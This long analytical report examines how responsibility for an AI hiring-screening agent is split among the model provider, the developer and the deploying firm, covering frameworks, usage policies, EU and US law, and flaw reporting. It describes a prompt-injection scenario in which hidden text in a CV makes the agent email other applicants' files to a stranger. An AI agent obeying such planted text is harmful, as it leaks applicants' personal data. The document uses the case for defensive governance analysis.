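Duties also depend on how autonomous the agent is. CoSAI uses six levels adapted from a scale for self-driving cars, from level 0, where the software only supplies information, to level 5, where people review its decisions only afterwards. At levels 0 and 1, the organisation that uses the agent is accountable for its actions. At levels 2 and 3, the developer is accountable for the agent's behaviour and has to build the approval steps or enforce the limits. At levels 4 and 5, the developer shares that accountability with the supplier of the agent software, which contradicts the rule of one accountable party. The organisation using the agent remains accountable for setting the agent's boundaries and deciding when people step in.

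The screening agent is probably at level 4, because it ranks and rejects applicants without anyone's approval. If recruiters had to approve each list first, it would be at level 2. The deployer largely chooses the level, which creates a bad incentive because a firm that gives its agent more freedom is responsible for less of what the agent does. CoSAI offsets this somewhat by asking for more evidence at higher levels. At levels 2 and 3, it asks organisations to test every quarter whether people can override the agent. At levels 4 and 5, it asks them to test the emergency stop monthly or after each deployment, review permissions regularly and keep complete logs of the agent's actions.

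The Cloud Security Alliance takes the opposite approach in its model for agents. An "Agent Owner" is ultimately accountable for everything the agent does and can't delegate that accountability. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) likewise holds that whoever deployed an agent remains responsible for the outcome. OpenAI sells models to deployers, so it has an interest in holding them responsible, but having a single owner does remove the incentive to loosen control.

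### From a data leak to a biased ranking

CoSAI's main example is the case from the opening section, in which an attacker uses prompt injection to extract personal data through a customer-service chatbot. According to CoSAI, the model provider then usually blames the configuration, the cloud company blames its customer, and the application team blames the model. CoSAI instead asks which layer's controls failed and who has to repair each one.

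This division works well for the CV with hidden text, where the provider is responsible for the model's weakness, the developer for the query tool and the firm for the access it granted. Each party can find its own failure in a log or a test, and most can start fixing it without waiting for the others.

Each party can defend its own work when asked about the gap that the firm found with its matched pairs. The provider's own bias evaluation used short prompts and found a gap of 2 points. The developer can show that the instructions forbid discrimination and that the software sorts the scores correctly. The firm can show that every criterion is relevant to the job and that its careers page is unremarkable. All of this can be true, because the gap may appear only when the parts are combined. In that case CoSAI's first question has no clear answer, and no one is responsible for the gap although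 every component has an owner.

The rule can still work if the finished agent's results across groups are treated as a component in their own right. The firm should be accountable for those results, since it chose the agent, can test it as a whole and can switch it off. But accountability doesn't enable the firm to fix the cause of a gap between groups, so the rule needs two further duties. The developer is well placed to find the cause, because it can take the agent apart and test the pieces. Whoever controls the cause should then fix it, which means the provider if the gap persists when the model runs alone.

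The handover is the weak point because a provider can dispute that the gap is in its model. The contract should therefore specify which test settles such a dispute, how large a gap counts and who may repeat the test. CoSAI leaves the consequences for a party that neglects its duties to contracts, organisations' own policies and the law.

The firm also needs its own trigger for stopping the agent. CoSAI's sample table of interventions includes a halt within ten seconds of a safety violation. That suits a leak in progress, but no single ranking would trigger it. For bias, the trigger has to be a measured gap between groups, and someone has to be on duty to check the measurements.

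### Who should look for bias

One of the 247 control objectives in the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix requires every role to evaluate regularly for bias and fairness, with separate advice for each. The Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) advises providers to test their training and validation data, make fairness a condition for releasing a model and track the results across versions. It also advises them to disclose demographic biases and have a person approve model updates that affect high-risk decisions such as hiring.

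The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tells deployers to request the provider's fairness assessment, commission outside audits or impact assessments for sensitive uses, and assign human reviewers in hiring. One control, on background checks of an organisation's own staff and contractors, is close to the screening agent's case. If AI tools help with these checks, a qualified person must validate the results before any adverse employment decision, and the organisation must audit the tools for bias on a schedule.

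This suits the biased ranking better than CoSAI's charts because it doesn't assume that a provider can fix the bias alone. The fairness measures that the Alliance suggests to providers include demographic parity, which means that an equal share of each group is selected. They also include equalised odds, which means that qualified people have the same chance of selection whatever their group, and that the same is true of unqualified people. A provider can calculate either measure on its own test data, but it doesn't know who is qualified for the firm's vacancies.

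But when everyone shares a duty, it can easily happen that no one takes responsibility for it. The Alliance tries to prevent this by requiring a chart showing which staff and outside partners are accountable and responsible, though the firm and its suppliers still have to fill it in.

BSA, a software industry group, wants lawmakers to divide duties by role and by what each company can control. BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*, from December 2025, distinguishes between developers who create models or systems, integrators who build them into software, and deployers who use them. BSA opposes strict liability, under which a company can be liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. It argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and customers fall ill, the egg vendor should not be liable.

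The analogy works when the deployer's own conduct causes the harm, for example if the firm took a model sold for drafting letters and used it to rank people. It works less well for an inherited bias. A baker knows that eggs need cooking and for how long, but the firm has no reliable way to remove a model's preference for one group. BSA's principle of control would then make the provider responsible, at least for the repair. BSA represents software companies, and the comparison to an egg vendor favors them.

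*Responsibility For AI* (Norhashim, 2023) reports on a roundtable held in October 2023 by AI Singapore, a national research programme. Participants considered several other comparisons, including whether a model's maker is more like a supplier of raw materials or a manufacturer of components. Raw materials vary little, so their supplier is responsible mainly for general quality. A component manufacturer makes design decisions that affect the final product, and may be the only one with detailed knowledge of its flaws. Both are reasons to hold the manufacturer responsible for more.

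Models look more like components on this test. The hiring studies found gaps that differed in size and direction between models a buyer might have thought interchangeable, probably in part because of their makers' choices in post-training. The report also gives Norhashim's account of a comparison with universities, which don't answer for what their graduates do. That comparison seems the least convincing of the three, since graduates, unlike models, can be held to account themselves. The discussion took place before agents were common, but its point about who knows the flaws still applies.

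### What providers require of customers in hiring

A firm that uses a commercial model also has to follow the provider's usage policy, which may forbid the agent as designed. OpenAI doesn't allow customers to automate high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including employment, without human review. This rule has broadened since November 2025, when OpenAI's *Usage policies* covered high-stakes "decisions". The newer text covers "actions" and gives decisions, transactions and submissions as examples. The screening agent in its original form would break this rule because sending a rejection is plainly an action, even if a firm might have argued that a ranking is only a recommendation.

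Anthropic once prohibited automated decisions about people's employability altogether. Its *Usage Policy* now allows customers to pursue some high-risk uses under extra conditions. For employment-related uses, Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* mentions human oversight and disclosure that AI is involved, which apply only when consumers see the model's output and not to dealings between businesses. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which summarizes the version in effect since 12 November 2026, lists qualified human review, disclosure and independent safety controls.

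It's unclear how the limit to consumers applies to the firm. An applicant isn't a customer, and only recruiters see the ranking, but the rejection email goes directly to a member of the public. Asking Anthropic for a written answer before launch would be safer than choosing the reading that suits the firm.

Both companies rely on human review, but the experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that review does little to protect against bias if recruiters see the ranking first. A firm could therefore comply with the policy and still pass on nearly all of the model's bias.

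Providers also use contracts to limit their liability. Norhashim describes terms that supply a model "as is", although laws on unfair contracts restrict how much risk a seller can shift to the buyer. Some providers offer to cover customers' losses if the model infringes intellectual property. That is useful to a publisher but wouldn't help a firm facing a discrimination complaint.

OpenAI's guide for businesses leaves a similar gap. OpenAI tells deployers that they remain responsible for the outcome and suggests eight classes of attack and failure to test for, including prompt injection, poisoned memory and disclosure of sensitive data, but not bias. The omission is understandable in a guide for security managers, but a firm that tested only for these eight classes would still be responsible for any bias it missed.

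### Duties without access

Deployers can object that these schemes make them responsible for systems they can't inspect. *AI Adoption Among Non-tech Corporates* (Norhashim, 2026) reports on a November 2024 roundtable about companies outside the technology sector. These companies often play no part in building AI systems but are expected to interpret complex regulations, manage the risks and take responsibility for the results. The earlier roundtable added that model makers want to protect their trade secrets, and that buyers with few alternatives may face contracts they can't negotiate.

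The objection is weaker for measuring bias than for repairing it. The firm can run its matched pairs without access to the model's parameters, and it is better placed to do so than the provider. BSA's claim that deployers are best placed to understand the risks of a particular use holds for measuring bias. The firm can also stop using the agent at any time.

But the deployer can't inspect the training data or repair a closed model, so the objection seems right for these duties. Making the deployer accountable for them, as CoSAI does for training data when a firm runs the model itself, identifies someone to blame but doesn't make the outcome any fairer.

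The provider can hand over documents instead of access. CoSAI lists the minimum that each kind of supplier has to provide. Cloud companies and suppliers of agent software have to show a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines a company's controls so that its customers don't each have to. Model providers have to supply a model card (a description of the model, its tests and its limits), documentation of the training data, bias evaluations, the results of simulated attacks and an inventory of software components. The minimum for model providers doesn't include an outside report, so the firm may have to take the provider's word on bias.

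Security Boulevard's *The AI Shared Responsibility Gap* (2026) argues that naming owners is not enough without third-party proof, and proposes AI audits modelled on SOC reports. Such an audit could confirm practices a provider applies to all its customers, such as testing each version for bias and announcing changes. It wouldn't replace the firm's own test, because the auditor would examine the model without the firm's instructions and job criteria.

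The terms a firm can get also depend on its bargaining power. Norhashim notes that banks negotiate specific terms with model makers because banks are directly liable for failures and biases in their AI systems. A firm with 2,000 applications a month probably can't do that, but it can buy through a developer with more customers or choose a provider whose standard terms are good enough. Those terms should include notice of model changes. Without it, the firm can't know how long its test results remain valid, and it shouldn't use the model to rank people.

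### An allocation for the screening agent

The table assumes a software company built the agent on a closed model. If the firm has no contract with the provider, the developer has to obtain the provider's promises and pass them on to the firm. If the firm's own engineers built the agent, the firm takes on the developer's duties.

"Owner" means the party accountable for a duty, and duties that two parties might share appear as separate rows. A large provider is unlikely to promise a small customer that it will fix a bias, so the realistic term is a right to end the contract.

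| Duty | Owner | Evidence | Contract term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model for bias and for obedience to planted instructions | Provider | Results and model card for the exact version in use | Provider supplies both before the firm adopts a version, and reports weaknesses found later |
| Keep the model stable | Provider | Dated record of changes | A fixed version, with enough notice of its withdrawal to repeat every test |
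| Choose the job criteria and the records the agent may use | Firm | Signed list with a reason for each item | Developer adds no criterion or data source without consent |
| Turn the criteria into instructions | Developer | Current text and its history | Firm may read the instructions and learns of changes in advance |
| Restrict the query tool to one applicant's file | Developer | Test log of refused requests for other files | No launch until the tests pass |
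| Keep insults out of rejection emails | Developer | A fixed letter, or the named filter's error rates on emails | Developer answers for that filter, whoever made it |
| Compare the finished agent's results across groups | Firm | Matched-pair results and live shortlisting rates | A test copy of the agent, and freedom to show the results to auditors |
| Find the cause of a gap | Developer | Results with each part removed in turn | An agreed test and a deadline |
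| Repair a cause that lies in the model | Provider | Results on new pairs | Firm may leave without penalty if the gap remains |
| Have recruiters choose before they see the ranking | Firm | Both sets of choices | Provider confirms in writing that this meets its usage policy |
| Stop the agent | Firm | Regular timed tests of the stop | Developer builds the stop, and charges nothing while the agent is off |

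## Who answers for the harm in law

Contracts can settle which company pays for a failure, but they don't bind the applicants. Even if the developer has promised to cover the screening firm's losses, a rejected applicant can still sue the firm and a regulator can still fine it. The firm then has to recover the money from the developer, which may be unable to pay. Legal duties also differ a great deal between a biased ranking and a leaked file, and between Europe and the United States.

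### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 (available on EUR-Lex) classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. It exempts some systems that perform only narrow tasks, but not systems that profile people, so a ranking agent almost certainly counts as high-risk. Under the Act, a "provider" can be a company that supplies a general-purpose model or one that supplies a high-risk system, so the developer of the screening agent is also a provider, with its own duties.

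Model providers must keep technical documentation for regulators, explain the model's capabilities and limits to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act presumes are those trained with more than 10^25 operations, must also run adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. None of these duties requires the model to treat ethnic groups equally. The documentation for regulators must cover methods for detecting bias in the data, but the Act doesn't list those methods among the information that downstream companies must receive. A developer who wants the provider's bias results may have to secure them by contract.

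The developer has the most duties. It must manage risks to fundamental rights, govern its data, keep documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and write instructions for the deployer. It must also test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand. For hiring software, the developer assesses its own compliance, without an outside inspector.

The firm, as deployer, must follow those instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must tell applicants that it uses the system. If it has reason to think the system puts fundamental rights at risk, it must suspend use and inform the developer and the regulator. A shortlisting ratio of 0.77 in a careful test would probably be reason enough. Public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they use such a system, but an ordinary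 private employer doesn't have to.

### When the firm becomes a provider

A deployer can take on the developer's duties without meaning to if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A firm that bought a general office assistant and told it to rank applicants would become a provider by changing the assistant's purpose. A firm whose own engineers built the agent is a provider from the start. The Act expressly allows a contract to allocate the duties differently only when a deployer puts its name on a system.

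Fine-tuning a model seldom makes a customer the provider of a general-purpose model. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggests a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Fine-tuning on a few thousand CVs would use far less, but it could still count as a substantial modification of the screening system.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, spelled out what the original supplier of a system must give a new provider: documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and technical access for testing. But the supplier owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. A supplier could therefore write a restrictive policy, sell to employers anyway and refuse to help when one of them finds a gap.

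A separate rule requires the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its models, tools or components to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The rule exempts free and open-source tools, but not general-purpose models. This gives a developer who builds on an open-weight model a stronger claim to information than the model's licence would.

### Bias and cybersecurity in the AI Act

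The Act deals with bias mainly in Article 10, which requires developers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take steps to prevent and reduce them. This duty fits a company that trains its own hiring model. A developer that only writes instructions for a bought model has no training data, so Article 10 would probably apply only to its testing data. The model's preference for one ethnic group, learned in training, would then come under the broader duty to manage risks to fundamental rights.

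Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers cybersecurity. It requires high-risk systems to resist outsiders' attempts to change their use, outputs or performance, and lists poisoned training data, poisoned models, deceptive inputs and attacks on confidentiality. Prompt injection through hidden text in a CV is plainly such an attempt, though the article doesn't name it. Article 15 also covers systems that keep learning from their own biased outputs, so the Act doesn't fully separate bias from security.

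The Digital Omnibus confirmed that a high-risk system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products with digital elements. No equivalent product law exists for fairness, so a developer can't use a security certificate to answer questions about bias in the ranking.

The European Union also made it easier to look for bias. Its data protection law restricts the use of data about ethnicity, health and some other sensitive matters. The new Article 4a exceptionally allows deployers as well as developers to use such data to detect and correct bias, though it doesn't oblige deployers to look for bias. A firm may use the sensitive data only if synthetic or anonymised data won't work, so it must try invented CVs first, and it must delete the sensitive data once it has corrected the bias.

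The firm also can't pass the data to anyone else. If the firm measures the gap and the developer looks for its cause, the developer has to work without the applicants' ethnicity. The firm could send the developer matched pairs of invented CVs instead.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The duties for hiring systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027. Data Protection Report (2026) says the delay is meant to give the EU's standards bodies time to publish the technical standards.

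| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first prohibitions, and a duty to train staff, which the Omnibus has since softened |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to fine those providers, and several transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems sold before August 2026 |
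| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models sold before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for hiring and most other stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products |

AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, points out that the delay doesn't cover the remaining transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

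The high-risk rules apply to a private firm's existing system only if its design changes significantly after the starting date. A firm that launches its agent in November 2027 and doesn't change it could stay exempt indefinitely. But few agents go long without a new model, so whether firms stay exempt will depend largely on whether a new model counts as a significant design change.

Other European law already applies. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions made by software alone that seriously affect a person, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human involvement as an example. In the *SCHUFA* case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, the screening agent could still fall under the rule even if a recruiter clicks to confirm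 its result.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading American case concerns software that employers bought from a vendor. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over 40 and has a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's hiring platform and was rejected every time, sometimes within hours. In February 2023 he sued Workday, but not the employers, under federal laws against discrimination by race, age and disability.

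Workday replied that it only sells software. The federal statutes cover employers and employment agencies, and the court dismissed the original complaint. But the statutes also define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and Mobley's amended complaint relied on that. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin, in *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*, rejected the claim that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be an agent. According to the complaint, employers had handed Workday the traditional hiring task of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. The law firm Akin notes that the ruling relied heavily on how much the software decided by itself. The maker of a spreadsheet that filters applicants by an employer's own rule would not be an agent.

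In the same order, the court dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but kept those based on disparate impact. Under that theory, a practice that disadvantages a protected group can be unlawful even if no one intended to discriminate, unless the employer shows that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even then, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an available, less harmful alternative.

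On 16 May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed older applicants to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive reports that in March 2026 the judge rejected Workday's argument that the federal age law doesn't protect job applicants. In June the court let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead even for people who live and applied elsewhere. The law firm Duane Morris explains in *The Class Action Weekly Wire* that the court found it sufficient at that stage for the plaintiffs to allege that the scoring and rejections originated in California.

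In September, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. They argue that Workday used the same screening technology for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it discriminates. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the judge to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and that each customer chooses whether to switch them on. Workday also argues that applicants report the same silence and rejections from 112 employers that used a feature as from nearly 500 that didn't.

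The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins on the age group, the group's members could still bring individual cases, according to Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026), but few people would pay a lawyer to contest one rejected application. No court has yet found that the software discriminated, or that Workday was anyone's agent.

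Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age because the case data contain no ages. A firm that doesn't record its applicants' demographic groups would have the same gap in its evidence.

Under the agency theory, the screening firm remains liable as an employer for its own hiring, and the developer may be liable too. The theory fits the base model's provider poorly, because that company sells a general tool and the firm hasn't given it the job of rejecting applicants. The provider looks more like the maker of a spreadsheet, unless it also markets the model for hiring or runs the screening itself.

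### Colorado's retreat to disclosure

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the provisions the new law dropped, including the duty of reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, the yearly impact assessment, and a defence for companies that followed a recognised framework, such as NIST's, and found and fixed their own violations. Testing for bias therefore no longer gives a deployer that defence in Colorado.

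The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor signed in May 2026, mostly requires disclosure. From 1 January 2027, it applies to software that materially influences decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters. The developer must describe the system's intended uses, known limitations and training data, and give notice of important updates. The firm must tell applicants that it uses the software. Within 30 days of rejecting someone, it must explain in plain language what part the software played and how to ask for more information. If the agent puts forward about 10% of 2,000 monthly applicants, the firm could have to send 1,800 explanations a month.

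A rejected applicant can also ask for human review, where this is commercially reasonable. The reviewer must look at the underlying evidence, have authority to change the decision and not default to the software's output. People in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed biased advice closely, so this is a better standard than mere human approval, though it helps only applicants who ask for review.

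A tool's design affects whether the law applies. The act excludes tools that only summarise or organise information for human review, if they produce no score, ranking or recommendation that influences the outcome. It also excludes the communication of decisions, so it probably doesn't cover the insulting email. A base model's provider counts as a developer only if it intends, markets or contracts its model for such decisions, and not if someone builds the model into a decision-making tool without the provider's knowledge.

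Colorado adopted detailed rules on 19 November 2026. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) describes an October draft, which presumed that a tool had influenced a decision whenever the decision-maker saw its ranking and decided the same way. The draft also kept an employer responsible when a staffing company's software drew up the shortlist.

Only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties, and enforcement may not start on time. xAI has challenged the law in federal court. A court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request to block it, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). The state has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations". On behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objects in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing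 the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that such a promise isn't binding.

Applicants can't sue for a missing notice, but they can still sue for discrimination. National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* explains that the act sets out how courts may divide fault between developer and deployer in those cases. The documents each company kept will therefore affect how much of the blame it bears.

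### California's two sets of rules

California regulates hiring software through both discrimination law and privacy law. Since October 2025, the state Civil Rights Council's amended employment rules have expressly covered automated decision systems. Employers may not use a system that discriminates, and must keep the related records for four years. The rules' definition of an employer's agent is close to Mobley's theory, since it includes a company that screens applicants for the employer, even if software does the screening.

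The Council also made bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence, including its quality, how recent it was, its results and the employer's response. A firm that measured 0.77 and kept using the agent would have produced evidence against itself, while one that stopped the agent and found the cause could use that response in its defence. Testing isn't a complete defence, though, and the rules don't require it. New York City's Local Law 144, by contrast, prohibits employers from using many automated hiring tools without an independent bias audit from the past year.

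The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules apply from 1 January 2027 to larger businesses whose software replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions such as hiring. Applicants get a notice beforehand and can ask how the software reached its result. They can generally opt out, but an employer can refuse if it uses the software only to assess ability to do the job and the software works as intended without unlawfully discriminating. An employer relying on that exception needs evidence that it applies, and a matched-pair test is an obvious way to get it.

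### The federal government's position

The Trump administration has moved against both state AI laws and disparate-impact claims. In December 2025, an executive order told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and singled out Colorado's original act. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) counts the administration's efforts among the pressures that led Colorado to rewrite the act. An executive order can't cancel a state law, and Congress has not passed a statute that does.

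An order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest possible priority. The EEOC, which enforces federal job discrimination law, then closed its pending disparate-impact cases. It later moved to rescind parts of the guideline behind the four-fifths ratio as part of the same policy. In another episode of *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a Duane Morris partner overstates the order by describing it as outlawing the theory in EEOC actions. Congress wrote disparate impact into the main employment statute in 1991, and private plaintiffs can still rely on it, as the Mobley plaintiffs do. Firms can therefore still be sued for disparate impact even though the EEOC has withdrawn.

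Federal law also limits how a firm can correct a biased agent. An employer may not adjust test scores or use different cut-offs by race or sex, so the firm can't add points for the group that the agent marks down. In *Ames v. Ohio* (2025), the Supreme Court confirmed that members of majority groups don't have to meet a higher standard of proof, so an agent that favours Black applicants, as many recent models did in tests, also creates legal risk.

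### False statements by a deployer's chatbot

Courts have been unsympathetic to deployers who blame the software when an agent gives somebody false information. In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that customers could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The page it linked to ruled out claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

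In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia understood the airline to be arguing that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, finding that the chatbot was part of the website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

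The decision binds no other court, but two German courts have reached similar results. In February 2024, a court in Kiel held a business-information service responsible for a false entry that its software had generated about a company. In September 2025, a court in Hamburg ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from repeating a false claim about a campaign group's funding. In May 2025, however, a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI in a defamation case. ChatGPT had warned its user about errors, and the user hadn't believed the false story. Warnings may help a company that offers a general chatbot, but they are a weak defense for an airline when a customer has asked its chatbot about the airline's own fares.

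If the screening agent wrongly tells an applicant that a vacancy has closed, the firm should therefore expect a court to treat the statement as the firm's own. The insulting email might contain no false statement, but if it mocks the applicant's ethnicity or disability, it may support a claim of discrimination or harassment, even if the agent ranked the applicant fairly.

### How breach law differs

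Liability for a data leak depends largely on whether security was reasonable. The GDPR requires security measures appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the state of the art. In a December 2023 case about a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak alone doesn't prove the measures were inadequate, but that the organisation has to prove they were adequate. The court also held that fear that criminals will misuse the data can count as damage.

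An organisation with good security can therefore have a leak and owe no compensation. The same care is a much weaker defence when an agent produces a biased ranking. An employer can't defeat a disparate-impact claim just by showing that it tested the agent thoroughly and bought a reputable model, because it must justify the practice that produced the result. Colorado's abandoned duty of reasonable care would have brought the two areas of law closer together.

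The GDPR also sets deadlines for reporting a breach. The organisation in charge of the data must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, the organisation must also tell the people affected without undue delay. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring notification only for high-risk breaches, so firms should check the current text before planning around a deadline. Every US state also has a breach notification law. Since January 2026, California has required notice to the people affected within 30 days, the same limit as in Colorado.

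None of these laws requires a firm to write to applicants when it finds that its agent has been marking them down. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that a rejected candidate has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, though a refusal to give any information may count against the employer in court. Colorado's explanations cover individual decisions, not patterns across them. The regulator may thus learn of a leak of 500 files within three days, while a firm can keep a biased ranking that affects as many people to itself.

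### One biased ranking and one leak

Suppose a software company built the firm's agent on a closed model, and the firm finds that the agent shortlists one ethnic group at 0.77 times the rate of another. In the same month, the hidden text in a CV makes the agent email other applicants' files to a stranger.

| Who owes it, and to whom | After the biased ranking | After the data leak |
|---|---|---|
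| Firm to applicants | Compensation or another remedy if they prove discrimination; in Colorado from 2027, explanations and human review | Notice if the law's conditions are met; compensation if security was inadequate |
| Firm to regulators | In the EU from December 2027, a report and suspension of the agent if it puts fundamental rights at risk | In the EU, usually notice within 72 hours; in US states, it depends on the data and the numbers |
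| Developer to applicants | In the US, possibly liability as the firm's agent | Possibly liability for its own security failures |
| Developer to firm | Documentation, and whatever the contract promises | Prompt notice of the leak if it handles the data for the firm |
| Model provider to developer | Information on capabilities and limits in the EU | The same, including known weaknesses where a contract requires it |

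In Europe, the applicants' claim over the ranking would come under national discrimination law, because the AI Act doesn't provide compensation. If the matched CVs differed only in signs of ethnicity, the gap suggests direct discrimination. This doesn't require intent, and an employer usually can't justify it by business need. Once applicants present facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. But the applicants would still have to find those facts, and the firm holds the test results. The EU's new product liability rules cover software sold after 9 December 2026, but they don't compensate people for discrimination alone.

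In the United States, the same gap in real shortlisting rates could support a disparate-impact claim, and the firm would have to defend the ranking as job-related. It is unsettled whether using a model whose output changes with applicants' names also counts as intentional discrimination. The intentional-discrimination claims in Mobley v. Workday failed because the complaint didn't adequately allege intent. A firm that knew of its own test results and kept using the model would be in a worse position than Workday was.

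Responsibility for the leak is easier to assign. The firm decides why and how to use the applicants' data, which makes it the "controller" under the GDPR. A developer that hosts the agent for the firm is a "processor" and must tell the firm about the leak without undue delay. If both are partly at fault, an applicant can claim the whole loss from either one, and the company that pays can recover the other's share. The missing access check on the query tool would be hard to defend as appropriate security, since developers have known about prompt injection and excessive permissions for years.

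California's data breach notification law covers a name together with particular kinds of data, such as a social security number, a bank login or medical information. An ordinary CV may contain none of these, but an applicant's request for a disability adjustment may well include medical information. If such data leak because a larger business lacked reasonable security, each person affected can claim between $107 and $799 without proving a loss, which comes to between about $2.6 million and $19.2 million for 24,000 Californians. There is no comparable set amount for the six people a month who miss the shortlist, and each of them would first have to discover that the agent had treated them unfairly.

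## Handling reports of failures after release

Some failures will get past every test, and the firm will hear about them from an applicant, a recruiter or an outside researcher. Someone at the firm has to receive the report, reproduce the failure, classify it, send it to an owner who can fix it, and close the report once the fix has worked. Software companies have long handled security flaws this way, and several AI providers run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Reports of bias fit this process badly, mainly because a single case rarely proves that a system is biased.

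### From receipt to closure

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Developers said that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user reached it (a website, say, or another company's product) and where the user was, because local laws differ. Most of the forms asked only for the model's name or left the rest to an open text box. A rejected applicant knows almost none of these details, so the firm should ask applicants only for the vacancy and the date, and take the rest from its own logs.

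Reproducing a reported failure is harder than with ordinary software because the same input can produce different outputs. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) describes staff failing to reproduce a report and not knowing whether they had made a mistake, the reporter had, or the failure happened only about once in 100 tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

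A single logged case is enough to confirm a data leak. If the log shows that the agent emailed one applicant's file to another applicant, reproducing the leak only helps to find its cause.

A single rejection is much weaker evidence, because a fair agent also rejects qualified people. A matched pair with different outcomes is weak evidence too. In the firm's first test, 15% of pairs got different decisions, and a fair agent that was equally erratic would produce just as many. The firm would need about 240 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the 7 points it found in that test. A researcher could make a stronger case by running one pair many times. If the agent shortlisted the first version in 45 of 50 runs and the second in only 10, it would clearly be reacting to whatever differed between them. The agent might react the other way to a different CV, so the firm would need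 to test many CVs to learn whether a whole group was at a disadvantage.

The sorting questions from earlier determine who gets the report, and a report with two causes gets two owners. The firm closes a report only when it has evidence that the failure is fixed, and informing the provider is not enough. For an attack, the firm repeats the original and some variations and checks that none gets through. For bias, it runs new pairs through the whole agent.

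The people who do this work also receive many poor reports. Google stopped accepting reports about its open-source products after a surge of invalid AI-generated submissions (Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google's *Expanding Transparency* says the company's reward programme received 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023, and that reports were three times as long. The screening firm can protect itself by asking researchers for a file it can run instead of a long written description. It can't reasonably ask applicants for such a file, so they need a separate, simpler form.

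### Where the laboratories draw the line

OpenAI has separate bug bounties for security and safety. It launched the safety programme in March for risks that don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability, and the two teams can pass reports to each other (OpenAI, 2026). The programme covers attacks in which an attacker's text hijacks a user's agent and makes it leak sensitive information or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, if the reporter can show plausible and material harm. It excludes general jailbreaks, such as those that only produce rude language or information anyone can find with a search engine.

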